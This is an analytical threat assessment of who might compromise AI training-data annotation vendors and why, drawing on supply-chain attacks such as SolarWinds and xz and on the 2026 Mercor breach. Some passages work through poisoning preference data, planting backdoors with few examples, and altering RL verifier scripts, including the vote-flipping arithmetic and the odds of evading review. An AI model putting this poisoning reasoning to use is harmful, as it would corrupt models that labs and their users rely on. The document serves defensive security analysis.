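# Who might compromise an AI data annotation vendor, and why

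## What annotation vendors hold and what an attacker could want from it

An annotation vendor is a firm that supplies AI developers with training data made by people: labels on text and images, judgements about which of two answers is better, example answers written by experts, grading rubrics and practice tasks. Its biggest customers are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A lab may need forty tax lawyers one month and two hundred Portuguese-speaking nurses the next, and it is easier to pay an outside firm to find, test and manage them than to hire them directly.

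Part of the work of making a model is therefore done on systems the lab does not run, by people it has never met. A compromise is any event that lets someone read, alter or block the vendor's work for a client beyond what the client agreed to. Hacking is the obvious case, but a contractor who sells screenshots of a project also compromises the vendor, as does a part-owner who looks through a competitor's files.

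### From labels to simulated workplaces

Labelling is the oldest and simplest of these services. A worker reads a comment from a web forum and marks the emotion in it, and a model learns from many thousands of these labels. Even this simple task is easy to get wrong. According to a profile of the vendor Surge AI by Contrary Research, an investment research group, Surge relabelled a Google dataset of Reddit posts in 2022 and judged 30% of the original labels severely wrong, including shouts of excitement marked as anger. Surge had a reason to find bad labels because it sells better ones. Still, if honest mistakes were anywhere near that common in a Google dataset, a client could not expect to detect deliberate ones just by finding wrong labels.

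From about 2022, the labs wanted skilled judgement more than bulk labels. Experts wrote example answers for models to imitate, compared models' answers, and tried to prompt models into breaking their safety rules. They also wrote rubrics (scorecards listing what a good answer must contain) and verifiers, which check answers automatically.

The newest product is the reinforcement learning (RL) environment, a simulated workplace with automatically scored tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. One might contain a replica of an accounting program, a month of invented invoices and a script that checks whether the books balance. According to Contrary Research, Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments in a single year. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the vendor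 had bought Deeptune, a company that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Some suppliers start from real material. Ooak, a Paris startup, licenses data from companies to build its simulated offices, according to Shao's *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (2026). Such a firm may therefore hold the records of businesses that have never trained an AI model.

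### One comparison, from the lab to the model

Suppose a lab wants its model to give safer medical advice. It writes grading instructions that give accuracy more weight than friendliness and require answers to mention serious drug interactions. It sends these to a vendor, often under a code name, along with a set of questions and its model's current answers.

The vendor picks the workers. Surge recruits them through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, whose website does not mention Surge. According to Contrary Research, applicants take tests that imitate the work, and those who pass work remotely on their own devices. Other arrangements involve more companies. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based on a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes "complex webs of contractors" between the workers and the technology companies that use their output.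 A lab that gets its data this way may have no idea who made a given judgement.

A contractor sees the question "May I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" and two answers. Answer A warns that the two drugs can interact and suggests asking a pharmacist. Answer B simply says yes. She chooses A and writes a sentence explaining why. The vendor then checks her work. Surge, for example, uses hidden quizzes, manual review and software that tracks each worker's performance. After the check, the vendor delivers a record containing the question, both answers, her choice and her reason. Preference data consists of thousands of these records.

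In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the lab uses these records to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score *r*. The scores have to predict the contractors' choices, usually through this formula:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If 80 of 100 contractors prefer A, the best fit puts A's score about 1.39 above B's, because the natural logarithm of 80/20 is about 1.39. The lab then trains its main model to produce answers that score highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, but the contractors' choices still determine which answers the model learns to favour. This contractor's click pushed the model slightly towards warning people about ibuprofen, but nobody can locate the click's effect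 inside the finished model.

Each comparison is one of thousands, but a lab may use a single rubric or verifier script to grade a model's attempts repeatedly. An attacker who can change that rubric or script can therefore affect every later grade.

### The main firms

Scale AI, founded in 2016, is the best-known annotation vendor. Its latest confirmed valuation is $29 billion, set when Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake, and its customers include Meta, the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of War, according to *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026). *Meta-backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scale had roughly 1,300 full-time staff by mid-2026 and is aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue for the year. Accounts differ on which labs still use it. Contrary Research says that OpenAI, Google,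 Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts after the Meta deal, while Faisal writes that several clients "paused" their business and still names OpenAI and Google among the labs that Scale's frontier team serves.

Surge AI had $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024, compared with Scale's $870 million. It had about 250 employees and more than a million gig workers in 50 countries. According to Contrary Research, its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, and the US Army and Air Force. Surge publishes little about itself, and these figures are two years old. The market has grown considerably since then.

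Mercor has grown fastest. It started in 2023 as a hiring tool, and in November 2026 Foody announced $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion, with more than five million experts in the company's network. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) cites a financial document obtained by The Information that put Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. Roughly two thirds of revenue goes to contractors, so sales overstate the company's size.

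Turing began by placing software engineers and moved into training data after OpenAI hired it in 2022 to help with a code-writing model. The Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that Turing's revenue tripled to $300 million in 2024 and that it names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta as clients. Contrary Research counts over three million developers in Turing's pool.

Annotation vendors' client lists overlap heavily. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all appear on Surge's and Turing's, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) names the same three as Mercor customers. One break-in can therefore expose several competing labs, which makes a large vendor a better target than its size alone would suggest. The overlap also offers some protection, since a lab that spreads its work over four vendors leaves only part of it with each. The range of clients may soon widen, as Mercor plans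 to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants Chinese AI developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### What a vendor holds

The first materials to consider are client instructions and project names, because every project needs them and many people have to read them. They reveal what a lab thinks its model does badly and what it wants to sell next. For example, a long set of instructions about Brazilian tax returns suggests a planned product for Brazilian accountants. These documents leak easily. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in publicly accessible Google Docs (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*).

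The vendor also sees answers from unreleased models, because contractors often judge a model's answers to help improve it before release. A few hundred of these answers would give a rival an impression of how good the next release will be. A very large number could be used for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

Vendors also hold finished datasets, with their rubrics and environments. Contrary Research reports that Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024 and that Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. The value of a stolen copy is at most these sums and probably well below them, because much of the work targets the weaknesses of one particular model at one moment and becomes less useful as models improve.

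Vendors also hold identity records. To vet and pay people, a vendor needs their names, contact and payment details, work histories and often proof of identity. These records are as useful to a fraudster as any other company's personnel files, but there are millions of them. Someone who wants to recruit a person inside a project would find a list of who works on what more useful than the bank details.

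Some projects also hold data about the public. According to Smith (2025), contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that they saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. They said unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on other clients' projects. The workers had found the work through Alignerr and Outlier, a platform that Scale owns.

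Finally, vendors may hold logins to client systems. People at the vendor need accounts on the lab's side when the lab runs the comparison tool itself or shares files and messages with the vendor's project managers. How useful these accounts are to an intruder depends on how the lab set them up. An account that opens a shared drive may be far more useful than one that opens only an annotation screen.

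The lab normally keeps the model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, and does not share them with vendors. An attacker who breaks into a vendor can therefore get material for making or understanding a model, but at most a possible first step towards getting the weights.

### Reading and writing

Read access lets an attacker see or copy what a vendor holds, and write access lets them change the data it delivers. The two are useful to different attackers, though an attacker can get both at once. For example, outsiders could edit some of the exposed Scale files that Ticong describes.

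An attacker with read access has succeeded once they copy the data, and discovering the theft later does not undo it. An attacker with write access needs the altered records to pass the vendor's checks and the lab's own, stay in the dataset until training starts, and then have an effect large enough to matter but small enough to escape notice. If the lab finds the changes later, it can remove the data and train again. Thieves and competitors will mostly be content to read data. Altering it appeals to attackers who want to change the model's behavior, and takes patience and some knowledge of how the lab trains.

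In the ibuprofen example, suppose a saboteur reverses 20 of the 80 votes for the careful answer, leaving 60 against 40. The gap between the two scores falls from 1.39 to 0.41, but the reward model still scores the careful answer higher. To change which answer scores higher, the saboteur would have to reverse more than 30 of the 100 votes. (This is only a sketch, because a real reward model pools comparisons across many questions.) Crude tampering with a broad tendency therefore requires changing a large share of the data. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a chosen trigger, may require far less, because no honest examples contain the trigger and so none counteract it. Researchers have tested this in poisoning experiments.

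Every contractor has a little write access from the first day, because the job is to write judgements. An outsider would have to steal that access. Someone who maintains a scoring script has rather more of it than someone who chooses between A and B.

Blocking is the remaining kind of compromise. An intruder who locks the vendor's files stops deliveries without needing to understand anything in them.

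### Goals, and other ways to reach them

Seven goals cover most of what an attacker could want. An attacker could reach each one by at least one alternative route that does not involve the vendor.

| Goal | What the actor would do at the vendor | Access | An alternative route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Demand payment over stolen or locked files, or sell identity records | Read or block | Extort some other company |
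| Copying a model's abilities | Take datasets, rubrics and model outputs | Read | Question the lab's public model and train on its answers |
| Learning a rival's plans | Read instructions and project names | Read | Hire the rival's former staff |
| Damaging a model | Deliver wrong judgements or faulty scoring | Write | Disrupt the lab's public service |
| Planting a hidden behaviour | Slip crafted examples into a dataset | Write | Publish crafted text where labs collect training data |
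| Shaping the opinions a model expresses | Tilt judgements on political or moral questions | Write | Put pressure on the lab openly |
| Reaching the client's own systems | Use the vendor's logins | Read, then whatever the login allows | Trick the lab's own employees |

The actor who breaks in may not be the one who benefits. A criminal group that steals a dataset for ransom may sell it to a company that would not have risked stealing it. The lab then suffers the same damage as from industrial espionage, even though the group's motive was money.

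Possible attackers can be compared by rating their intent, capability and opportunity as low, moderate or high. Intent is whether an actor wants to do this to this kind of firm, capability is whether it has the skill and money, and opportunity is whether it has a way to get access. Intent is high if the actor has gone after annotation vendors or very similar suppliers before, moderate if it has a plain motive and a record against other targets, and low if its motive can only be imagined. Capability is high if the actor could beat a vendor with competent security and use what it got, moderate if it needs the vendor to have left a security gap, and low if it would probably fail even then. Opportunity is high if the actor already has legitimate access or can get it by applying for work, moderate if it must first find a common kind of weakness, and low if several separate barriers stand in the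 way. An actor needs all three, so a single low rating matters more than an average would suggest. Opportunity is the least stable rating, since a flaw in widely used software can raise it for every actor overnight.

Each candidate should be assessed on whether it has an easier way to reach the same goal, counting money, time and the risk of getting caught. This matters mainly for judging intent. A company may badly want to copy a competitor's model and still have little reason to break into a vendor if it can learn nearly as much by paying for an ordinary subscription. The test works less well for opportunists, who try many targets and break into whichever ones they can. Any firm that runs common software may be hit this way. Mercor was breached in March 2026 in what 茄子 describes as a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through a supplier. For opportunists, a more useful test is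 whether the vendor is easier to rob than other companies. Each candidate's section below ends with the three ratings and the reasons for them.

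## What attacks on software suppliers show about who attacks suppliers

Too few attacks on annotation vendors are public to show who tends to attack them or why. Software makers and IT service firms have a much longer public record of attacks, and they are comparable to annotation vendors because many clients trust each of them with sensitive access or material. Five attacks on such firms are especially well documented. They help most with judging intent, because they show who made the effort to attack a supplier and what the attackers did once they had access.

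### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Many US government agencies ran it. Intruders may have been inside SolarWinds' systems as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

They spent most of that year looking around. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* describes them reading staff email and moving files that probably contained source code. In October 2019 they tested whether they could add code to Orion. In early 2020 they carried out the real attack by tampering with the automated system that turns source code into a finished program. They didn't change the stored source code, so their addition appeared only at the last step. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds sent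 the altered program to its customers as an ordinary update. The added code contacted a server that the attackers controlled and gave them a hidden way into the customer's network.

The security firm FireEye found the attack only because it was a victim. It detected intruders in its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that Orion was the problem, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021). By then the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for up to 22 months, and customers had been running altered updates for up to eight months.

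Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an altered version. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers went on to hack fewer than 100 of them. Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber, put the count at at least nine federal agencies and 100 companies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The counts may differ because the attackers also broke in by means other than Orion. On either count, they hacked well under 1% of the customers who had downloaded their code.

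Part of that gap was luck, because some customers never installed the update and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the code could not contact the attackers. But the attackers also chose among the customers they could reach. SolarWinds found that only a very small proportion of customers with online servers had any traffic with the attackers' server.

The SolarWinds attackers chose targets worth spying on. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), issued with the FBI and two intelligence agencies, called the operation "an intelligence gathering effort". In April 2021 the White House named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, as the perpetrator, with high confidence. Russian officials had disputed earlier reports that blamed the Kremlin, according to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*.

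Neuberger thought the attack's scope made it more than an isolated case of espionage, and the White House warned that, with its access, the SVR could have disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems as well as spying on them. But the official accounts describe the SVR stealing information, not breaking anything.

### Four other attacks

Other attackers have used suppliers for different purposes, and some of them stayed hidden for longer.

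| Attack | Attacker | Purpose | Reach | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds (2019–2020) | Russia's foreign intelligence service | Espionage | Up to 18,000 downloads; about 100 companies and nine US agencies exploited | Up to 22 months after entry, 8 after the first altered update |
| Cloud Hopper (2010s) | Hackers working with China's Ministry of State Security | Theft of business secrets | At least eight IT providers; clients in at least 12 countries | About two years at one provider; some victims may never have known |
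| NotPetya (2017) | Russian military intelligence | Destruction | Users of one Ukrainian accounting program, then computers in 65 countries | Damage visible the same day; first altered update some two months earlier |
| 3CX (2021–2023) | North Korean state hackers | Probably money | A phone program with 600,000 client organisations; few targeted | About 17 months for the first altered program, under a month for the second |
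| xz (2021–2024) | Unknown | Hidden access to Linux computers | Mostly pre-release versions of Linux | 29 months after the first contribution, 5 weeks after the malicious code |

The Cloud Hopper campaign is the closest match to a break-in at an annotation vendor. Its victims were managed service providers, firms that run other companies' computers. Rosenstein, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, described them as firms that others trust to store and process confidential business information, which fairly describes an annotation vendor too. US prosecutors charged two members of a group called APT10 over the campaign in December 2018. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, the group stole administrators' passwords from the providers, used them to enter clients'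 networks, and copied intellectual property. These remain allegations, and China denies them.

A later Reuters investigation, *Inside the West’s failed fight against China’s ‘Cloud Hopper’ hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019), identified eight providers, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM and Fujitsu. Their clients included the telecoms firm Ericsson and the US Navy’s largest shipbuilder. The hackers usually got in by tricking an employee with an email. They then looked for client data and for the machines that connected the provider to its clients.

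Much of the stealing was clumsy. One person who knew of the attacks compared some of the intruders to "drunken burglars" who got lost and seemed to take files at random. At Ericsson, they sometimes appeared to want project schedules and at other times product manuals, some of which were already public. Intruders like these would find plenty to take at an annotation vendor, where instructions and project names are left in shared folders.

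The providers' silence should worry a vendor's clients as much as the theft. Two former Hewlett Packard employees told Reuters that managers had cautioned against telling one client, the travel-booking company Sabre, everything they knew. US officials asked the affected providers to warn their customers but could not force them to. An annotation vendor would also be under pressure to stay quiet, because a lab that hears about a theft may take its next contract elsewhere. Contracts can help, and *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), Google's guidance on supply-chain attacks, recommends writing strict deadlines for reporting incidents into them.

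The NotPetya attack began with M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian businesses used to send tax information to the government. *Justice Department Charges Six Russian GRU Officers* (Fry and Rebo, 2020) summarises the US indictment, which alleges that officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, added malicious code to M.E.Doc updates in April, May and June 2017. The code sent back an identification number, similar to a tax number, for the organisations using each infected computer, so the hackers could have chosen particular victims from the list. Instead, on 27 June, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, they sent NotPetya out through an M.E.Doc update and let it spread from there.

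NotPetya scrambled files and demanded $300 in bitcoin, but not even its makers could have restored the files. The attack looked like extortion but was sabotage by a state. If someone locks a vendor's files and asks for money, a criminal is still by far the most likely culprit, but a ransom note is not proof. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* says three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion, and CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide. IT World Canada reported that the attackers were probably targeting Ukraine but that the program spread to 65 countries.

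The attack on 3CX, which makes software for phone and video calls, started at a different company. In 2021 North Korean hackers broke into Trading Technologies and put malicious code into X_Trader, a futures-trading program the company had already discontinued. According to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*, 97 people downloaded it. One was a 3CX employee, who installed it on a personal computer. The hackers took the employee's work passwords, got into 3CX, and altered the program it sends to its customers. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) calls this the first publicly reported case of one supply-chain compromise leading to another.

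Trading Technologies objects to that description. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports the company's statement that it had never supplied 3CX with anything and had no relationship with it. The objection is fair, and it makes the case more relevant to annotation vendors. 3CX could have vetted every one of its suppliers and still missed X_Trader, because an employee had installed it at home. Contractors at firms such as Surge also work on their own devices. Most of their passwords would give an attacker much less access than that employee's did, but a project manager's might give a good deal.

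The xz attacker gained access by contributing to the project, without breaking in. xz is a widely used file-compression program, then maintained by one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless improvement in October 2021, and then many more. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin worked too slowly and pressed him to share control. By December 2022 Jia Tan could change the program directly. In February 2024 Jia Tan hid malicious code among test files that nobody was likely to examine. The code would have let the attacker run commands on some Linux systems without logging in.

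A software engineer, Andres Freund, found the code five weeks later. By then, the altered versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems, according to TechTarget. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. A contractor who does accurate work for a year and is then promoted to checking others' work would follow much the same path, but would have a little write access from the start.

### Who attacks suppliers, and what they want

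Investigators have blamed four of the five attacks on the governments of Russia, China and North Korea. This probably overstates how concentrated the threat is. Most of the accusations come from the US government and Western security firms, which have little reason to publicise an operation by the United States or an ally. State involvement also helps make an attack famous, so the famous cases probably overrepresent states.

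More recent evidence points the same way, however, at least for tampering with a company's own software. Vanderlee and Carrera found that this was still rare in 2025 and early 2026, and that the few known cases were mostly espionage against deliberately small sets of targets. In one, hackers altered the installer for DAEMON Tools, a disk utility, to profile the computers it reached, then sent their more powerful tools only to the ones that interested them. In the costliest case, North Korean hackers compromised a developer at a cryptocurrency firm, changed the software that one customer used, and stole about $1.4 billion. North Korea is hard to classify because its hackers work for a state but are often after money, as criminals are.

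Open-source packages, which anyone can download and build into their own programs, attract a wider range of attackers. According to figures that Vanderlee and Carrera cite, the number of malicious packages discovered rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. These attacks take less planning, and defenders usually find them sooner. In March 2026 North Korean hackers altered axios, a package with over 100 million downloads a week, and the altered versions were removed within three hours. Criminals also profit from these attacks. One group spent months stealing passwords through altered packages, then sold them or worked with extortion gangs. An altered open-source package, LiteLLM, led to the Mercor breach. An annotation vendor therefore has to worry about attacks on its own suppliers as well as direct attacks on itself.

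Breaking into any one of these suppliers can give an attacker a way into dozens of companies, some of which may be suppliers themselves. CRN's *MSP Cyberattacks Part Of US Accusations Against Chinese Group* describes a later US case against Chinese hackers, in which the intruders went from one Californian provider into as many as seven customers' networks. Three of those customers were also managed service providers.

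Spies then break into only a few of the customers they can reach, partly because someone has to read what they steal and partly because each extra victim is another chance of being discovered. The SVR's SolarWinds campaign would probably have stayed hidden for longer if it had not included FireEye, which discovered it. Most SolarWinds customers were safe in practice because they did not interest the SVR enough to justify the extra work and risk.

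This should not reassure a frontier lab. An annotation vendor has fewer clients than SolarWinds, and a spy would pick the labs first from among them. The minor clients may well escape, as most Orion users did. The large vendors share so many clients that it would hardly matter which vendor the spy compromised.

Spies have also mostly preferred theft to sabotage. The SVR could have damaged thousands of networks but, as far as anyone has reported, only gathered information. APT10 had years of access to its victims and took documents. Sabotage usually ends an attacker's access because the victim notices and investigates, whereas a thief can return. NotPetya is the clear exception among the five, and Russia was already in conflict with the country it targeted. A state that expects to need a lab's secrets for years has a similar reason not to alter the data. That reason would weaken in a serious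 crisis, or if the state could alter data without anyone noticing.

### Altered software and altered training data

Past attacks on suppliers are a good guide to attacks that need only read access. A stolen file is equally useful whether it came from an IT provider or an annotation vendor, and the thief does not need the client to do anything with it. The providers breached in Cloud Hopper ran their clients' computers, so someone with a provider's passwords could do almost anything the provider could. An annotation vendor usually has much less control over its client's systems, which favours the labs.

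Write access is different, because software, unlike annotation data, acts as soon as someone runs it. The malicious code in SolarWinds contacted the attackers, who could see where it had landed and decide what to do next. The malicious code in M.E.Doc sent back users' identification numbers. A saboteur who submits a false preference judgement gets no such report, and cannot see whether the lab discarded it as a duplicate, outvoted it with other workers' judgements, mixed it with other vendors' data, or never used the batch. If the judgement does survive, it is one of a great many records that each have a small effect on the model during training.

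Getting past the checks is itself a gamble. Suppose a vendor rechecks 5% of its records at random and its reviewers recognise half of the altered ones they see. Each altered record then has a 97.5% chance of getting through. The chance that all of them get through falls as the number *n* grows:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ pass}) = 0.975^{\,n}$$

In an invented example, the chance that reviewers notice none of the altered records is about 60% with 20 altered records and about 8% with 100. Altering more records gives a saboteur more influence on the model, but also gives reviewers more chances to notice one. A backdoor eases this dilemma because it may need surprisingly few examples.

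The saboteur has one advantage over the makers of malicious software, because a false label looks like the honest mistakes that Surge found in Google's dataset. Hidden code that opens a computer to strangers has no innocent explanation, and Freund's discovery led the Linux distribution Debian to withdraw the altered version of xz the same day. By contrast, a vendor that finds three bad labels from one contractor will probably just remind the contractor of the guidelines.

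Attackers who alter software can also practise and make repairs. The SVR did a test run before its attack. When early users of the altered xz reported errors, Jia Tan published a corrected version within days, along with a false explanation. Someone who alters training data may wait months for the lab to release a model and then get a single result. That result can be fairly clear for a backdoor, because anyone with an account can type the trigger and see what happens. If the attacker tried to shift the model's opinions broadly, the result will be hard to interpret, because the lab will have changed hundreds of other things since the last model and the attacker cannot tell which of them affected the answers. The attacker could rehearse on a small model beforehand, but still would not know the lab's filters or the rest of its data.

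Cleaning up after an attack is harder for a lab than for a software customer. Debian could go back to an older version of xz, but a lab cannot remove a few hundred judgements from a finished model. It has to retrain at least part of the model or train it further to suppress the behaviour, and it cannot be certain that this has worked. An attack that alters data is less likely to succeed than one that alters software, but if it does succeed, the effects may last longer.

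SolarWinds is a much closer comparison for RL environments and verifiers, because they are software that the lab runs on its own machines. Someone who altered one could try to make it contact an outside server, as the Orion code did. SolarWinds customers who had installed Orion on machines without internet access were safe from that code, and a lab can likewise run a vendor's environments on isolated machines. Isolation would stop the code from sending information to the attacker or receiving commands, but an altered scoring script could still reward the wrong answers. None of the five attacks involved that kind of tampering.

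SolarWinds is thus good evidence that a state will spend two years on a supplier to steal from the supplier's clients, but much weaker evidence that a state would spend that long altering labels, when it might never learn whether the altered labels had any effect.

### The attacks nobody found

Any list of known attacks leaves out those that were never detected, and several of these five nearly went undetected. If the SVR had not targeted FireEye, the altered Orion updates might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Google's researchers reported in February 2022 that North Korean hackers had compromised Trading Technologies' website, but apparently did not realise that the site was offering the altered X_Trader program, which stayed up until August. The altered program was discovered in 2023, after the attack had spread to 3CX. Many of Cloud Hopper's victims may still not know they were compromised,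 according to Stubbs and colleagues.

Espionage probably makes up a larger share of attacks on software suppliers than the record shows. Victims notice when their files are destroyed, so the record probably includes most attacks like NotPetya. Theft leaves the files in place and is much easier to miss. This is another reason to expect that someone who compromises an annotation vendor would do it to steal data.

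Quiet sabotage would also be missing from the record of known cases. A few hundred false judgements in a training set cause no crash or odd network traffic, and no victim would know to complain. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried.

The record also cannot show how likely a supplier is to be attacked. Working out how often suppliers of a given size are attacked in a year would require knowing how many suppliers there were, how many attackers tried and failed, and how many succeeded without anyone noticing. Nobody has those numbers for software companies, let alone for annotation vendors. Five famous cases can support rating an actor's intent as low, moderate or high, but not giving a percentage.

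## Criminal groups that want money

In March 2026, criminals stole data from Mercor, an annotation vendor, and within a week a gang was advertising it for sale. This is the best-documented theft from an annotation vendor, so much of this section relies on it. The main sources are Mercor and the gang, and both had a commercial interest in how the theft was described, since Mercor wanted to keep its customers and the gang wanted to attract buyers.

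### From a security scanner to Mercor

The attack began two suppliers away from Mercor, with Trivy, a free program developers use to check their software for security flaws. Flare, a firm that monitors criminal forums, reports in *Supply Chain Ransomware* (2026) that an attacker took over one of Trivy's service accounts in February through a weakness that an automated scanner had flagged three months earlier. In March, attackers put malicious code into Trivy.

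The developers of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to more than 100 AI models, ran Trivy as part of their security checks. They believe this is how the attackers got a login for publishing new versions. The attackers used the login to release two malicious versions, with added code that searched each computer they were installed on for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

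The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but many companies' systems automatically fetch the newest version of such tools. The security firm CloudSEK found that the attack had collected secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected.

Reports give different dates for the malicious release. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) and the first lawsuit put it on 27 March, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it on 24 March, starting at 10:39 UTC. LiteLLM's date is almost certainly right, because it comes from the company whose software the attackers altered and fits Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which says that the intruder had access to Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March.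 The later date may come from confusion with Telnyx, another tool compromised in the same campaign, whose compromise became public on 27 March.

The thieves who took Mercor's data may have had a second way in, but the size of the theft is poor evidence for one. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous analysis of leaked samples, suggests there may have been one, partly because 40 minutes seems too short for such a large theft. But the thieves needed those 40 minutes only to collect keys, which they then had about six days to use. Copying four terabytes in six days takes an average of about 62 megabits a second, which many home internet connections can manage.

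### What the thieves took

A group using the name Lapsus$ claimed the theft and said it had about four terabytes of Mercor's data. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists the claimed contents as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. Hartman also writes that the thieves reportedly got in with a stolen login to Mercor's private network.

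Nearly three quarters of the claimed volume is therefore video and identity documents, which matter far more to Mercor's contractors than to a frontier lab. Preference data takes up very little space. A million comparisons at five kilobytes each would total five gigabytes, which could be in any of the three parts of the data without noticeably changing its size. So the four-terabyte figure, even if true, is almost no guide to how much the labs lost.

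Lapsus$ may not have had as much Mercor data as it claimed, and it had reason to exaggerate because it had data to sell. In August the police estimated that the whole campaign, across more than 1,000 organisations, had led to the theft of "at least 300 gigabytes", less than a tenth of what Lapsus$ claimed to have from Mercor alone. But the police figure is a minimum, given before they had finished going through 100 terabytes seized at one address, and it may leave out thefts by other groups using the same stolen keys.

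Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include workplace chat messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The anonymous analysis also describes records of client projects, including answers from unreleased models. Its writer got the files from the thieves, and nobody has publicly confirmed what they contain.

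Mercor finished its investigation in June and confirmed that the intruder had downloaded data, but it has not confirmed the four terabytes. In its closing statement, Mercor (2026) said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. The first lawsuit gives a figure of more than 40,000 people. Both could be right, since 40,000 is under 1% of five million.

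Mercor said that the effect on customer information was "very limited" because many customers run projects on their own platforms. This is plausible, and it is useful for other labs to know, since data that never leaves a lab's platform cannot be stolen from the vendor. But some customer data could still have been taken, and even a small theft could matter, because a grading rubric only a few pages long may be one of the more valuable things a vendor holds. Mercor privately gave each customer the findings that concerned it, so the labs probably know much more than the public does.

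### TeamPCP and Lapsus$

Security researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP, a group that became known in late 2025 for hiding malicious code in open-source tools. Lapsus$ is the name of an older gang known for tricking employees out of their passwords. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got Mercor's data, and Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about it. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* concludes that the evidence points towards TeamPCP, even though the claim was made under the Lapsus$ name.

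TeamPCP may have stolen the credentials and let Lapsus$ use them to steal the data, or it may have done both and used Lapsus$ only to sell the data. A later case fits the second explanation better. On 19 May TeamPCP offered internal code from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many developers store their work, for $50,000. Within two days it had withdrawn the offer and Lapsus$ was selling the same code for $95,000. Even so, Flare could not tell whether the two groups had a standing partnership, a brokerage arrangement or a single deal.

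The groups' names may not mean much. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told KrebsOnSecurity that TeamPCP was "a peer community" of skilled individuals with no single operator. Its members shared a chat server with people from several other extortion groups. In May, TeamPCP held a contest with a $1,000 prize for whoever could compromise the most popular software packages, and offered to buy any useful access the contestants gained.

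Paying one group may not protect a vendor, because other groups may hold copies of the same files and are not bound by any promise the first group makes.

### Clients, courts and police

WIRED reported in early April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the thieves had got its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach* reports that a spokesperson said the breach did not affect OpenAI's users. Anthropic made no public comment at the time, though GRC Report lists it among the labs that were reviewing their exposure.

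By late June, Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it since the breach. If that includes Meta, the pause lasted less than three months. The funding round in November valued Mercor at twice its price before the breach. The labs apparently needed Mercor enough to keep using it, but demand for training data was growing so fast that its recovery is weak evidence of how a smaller vendor would fare.

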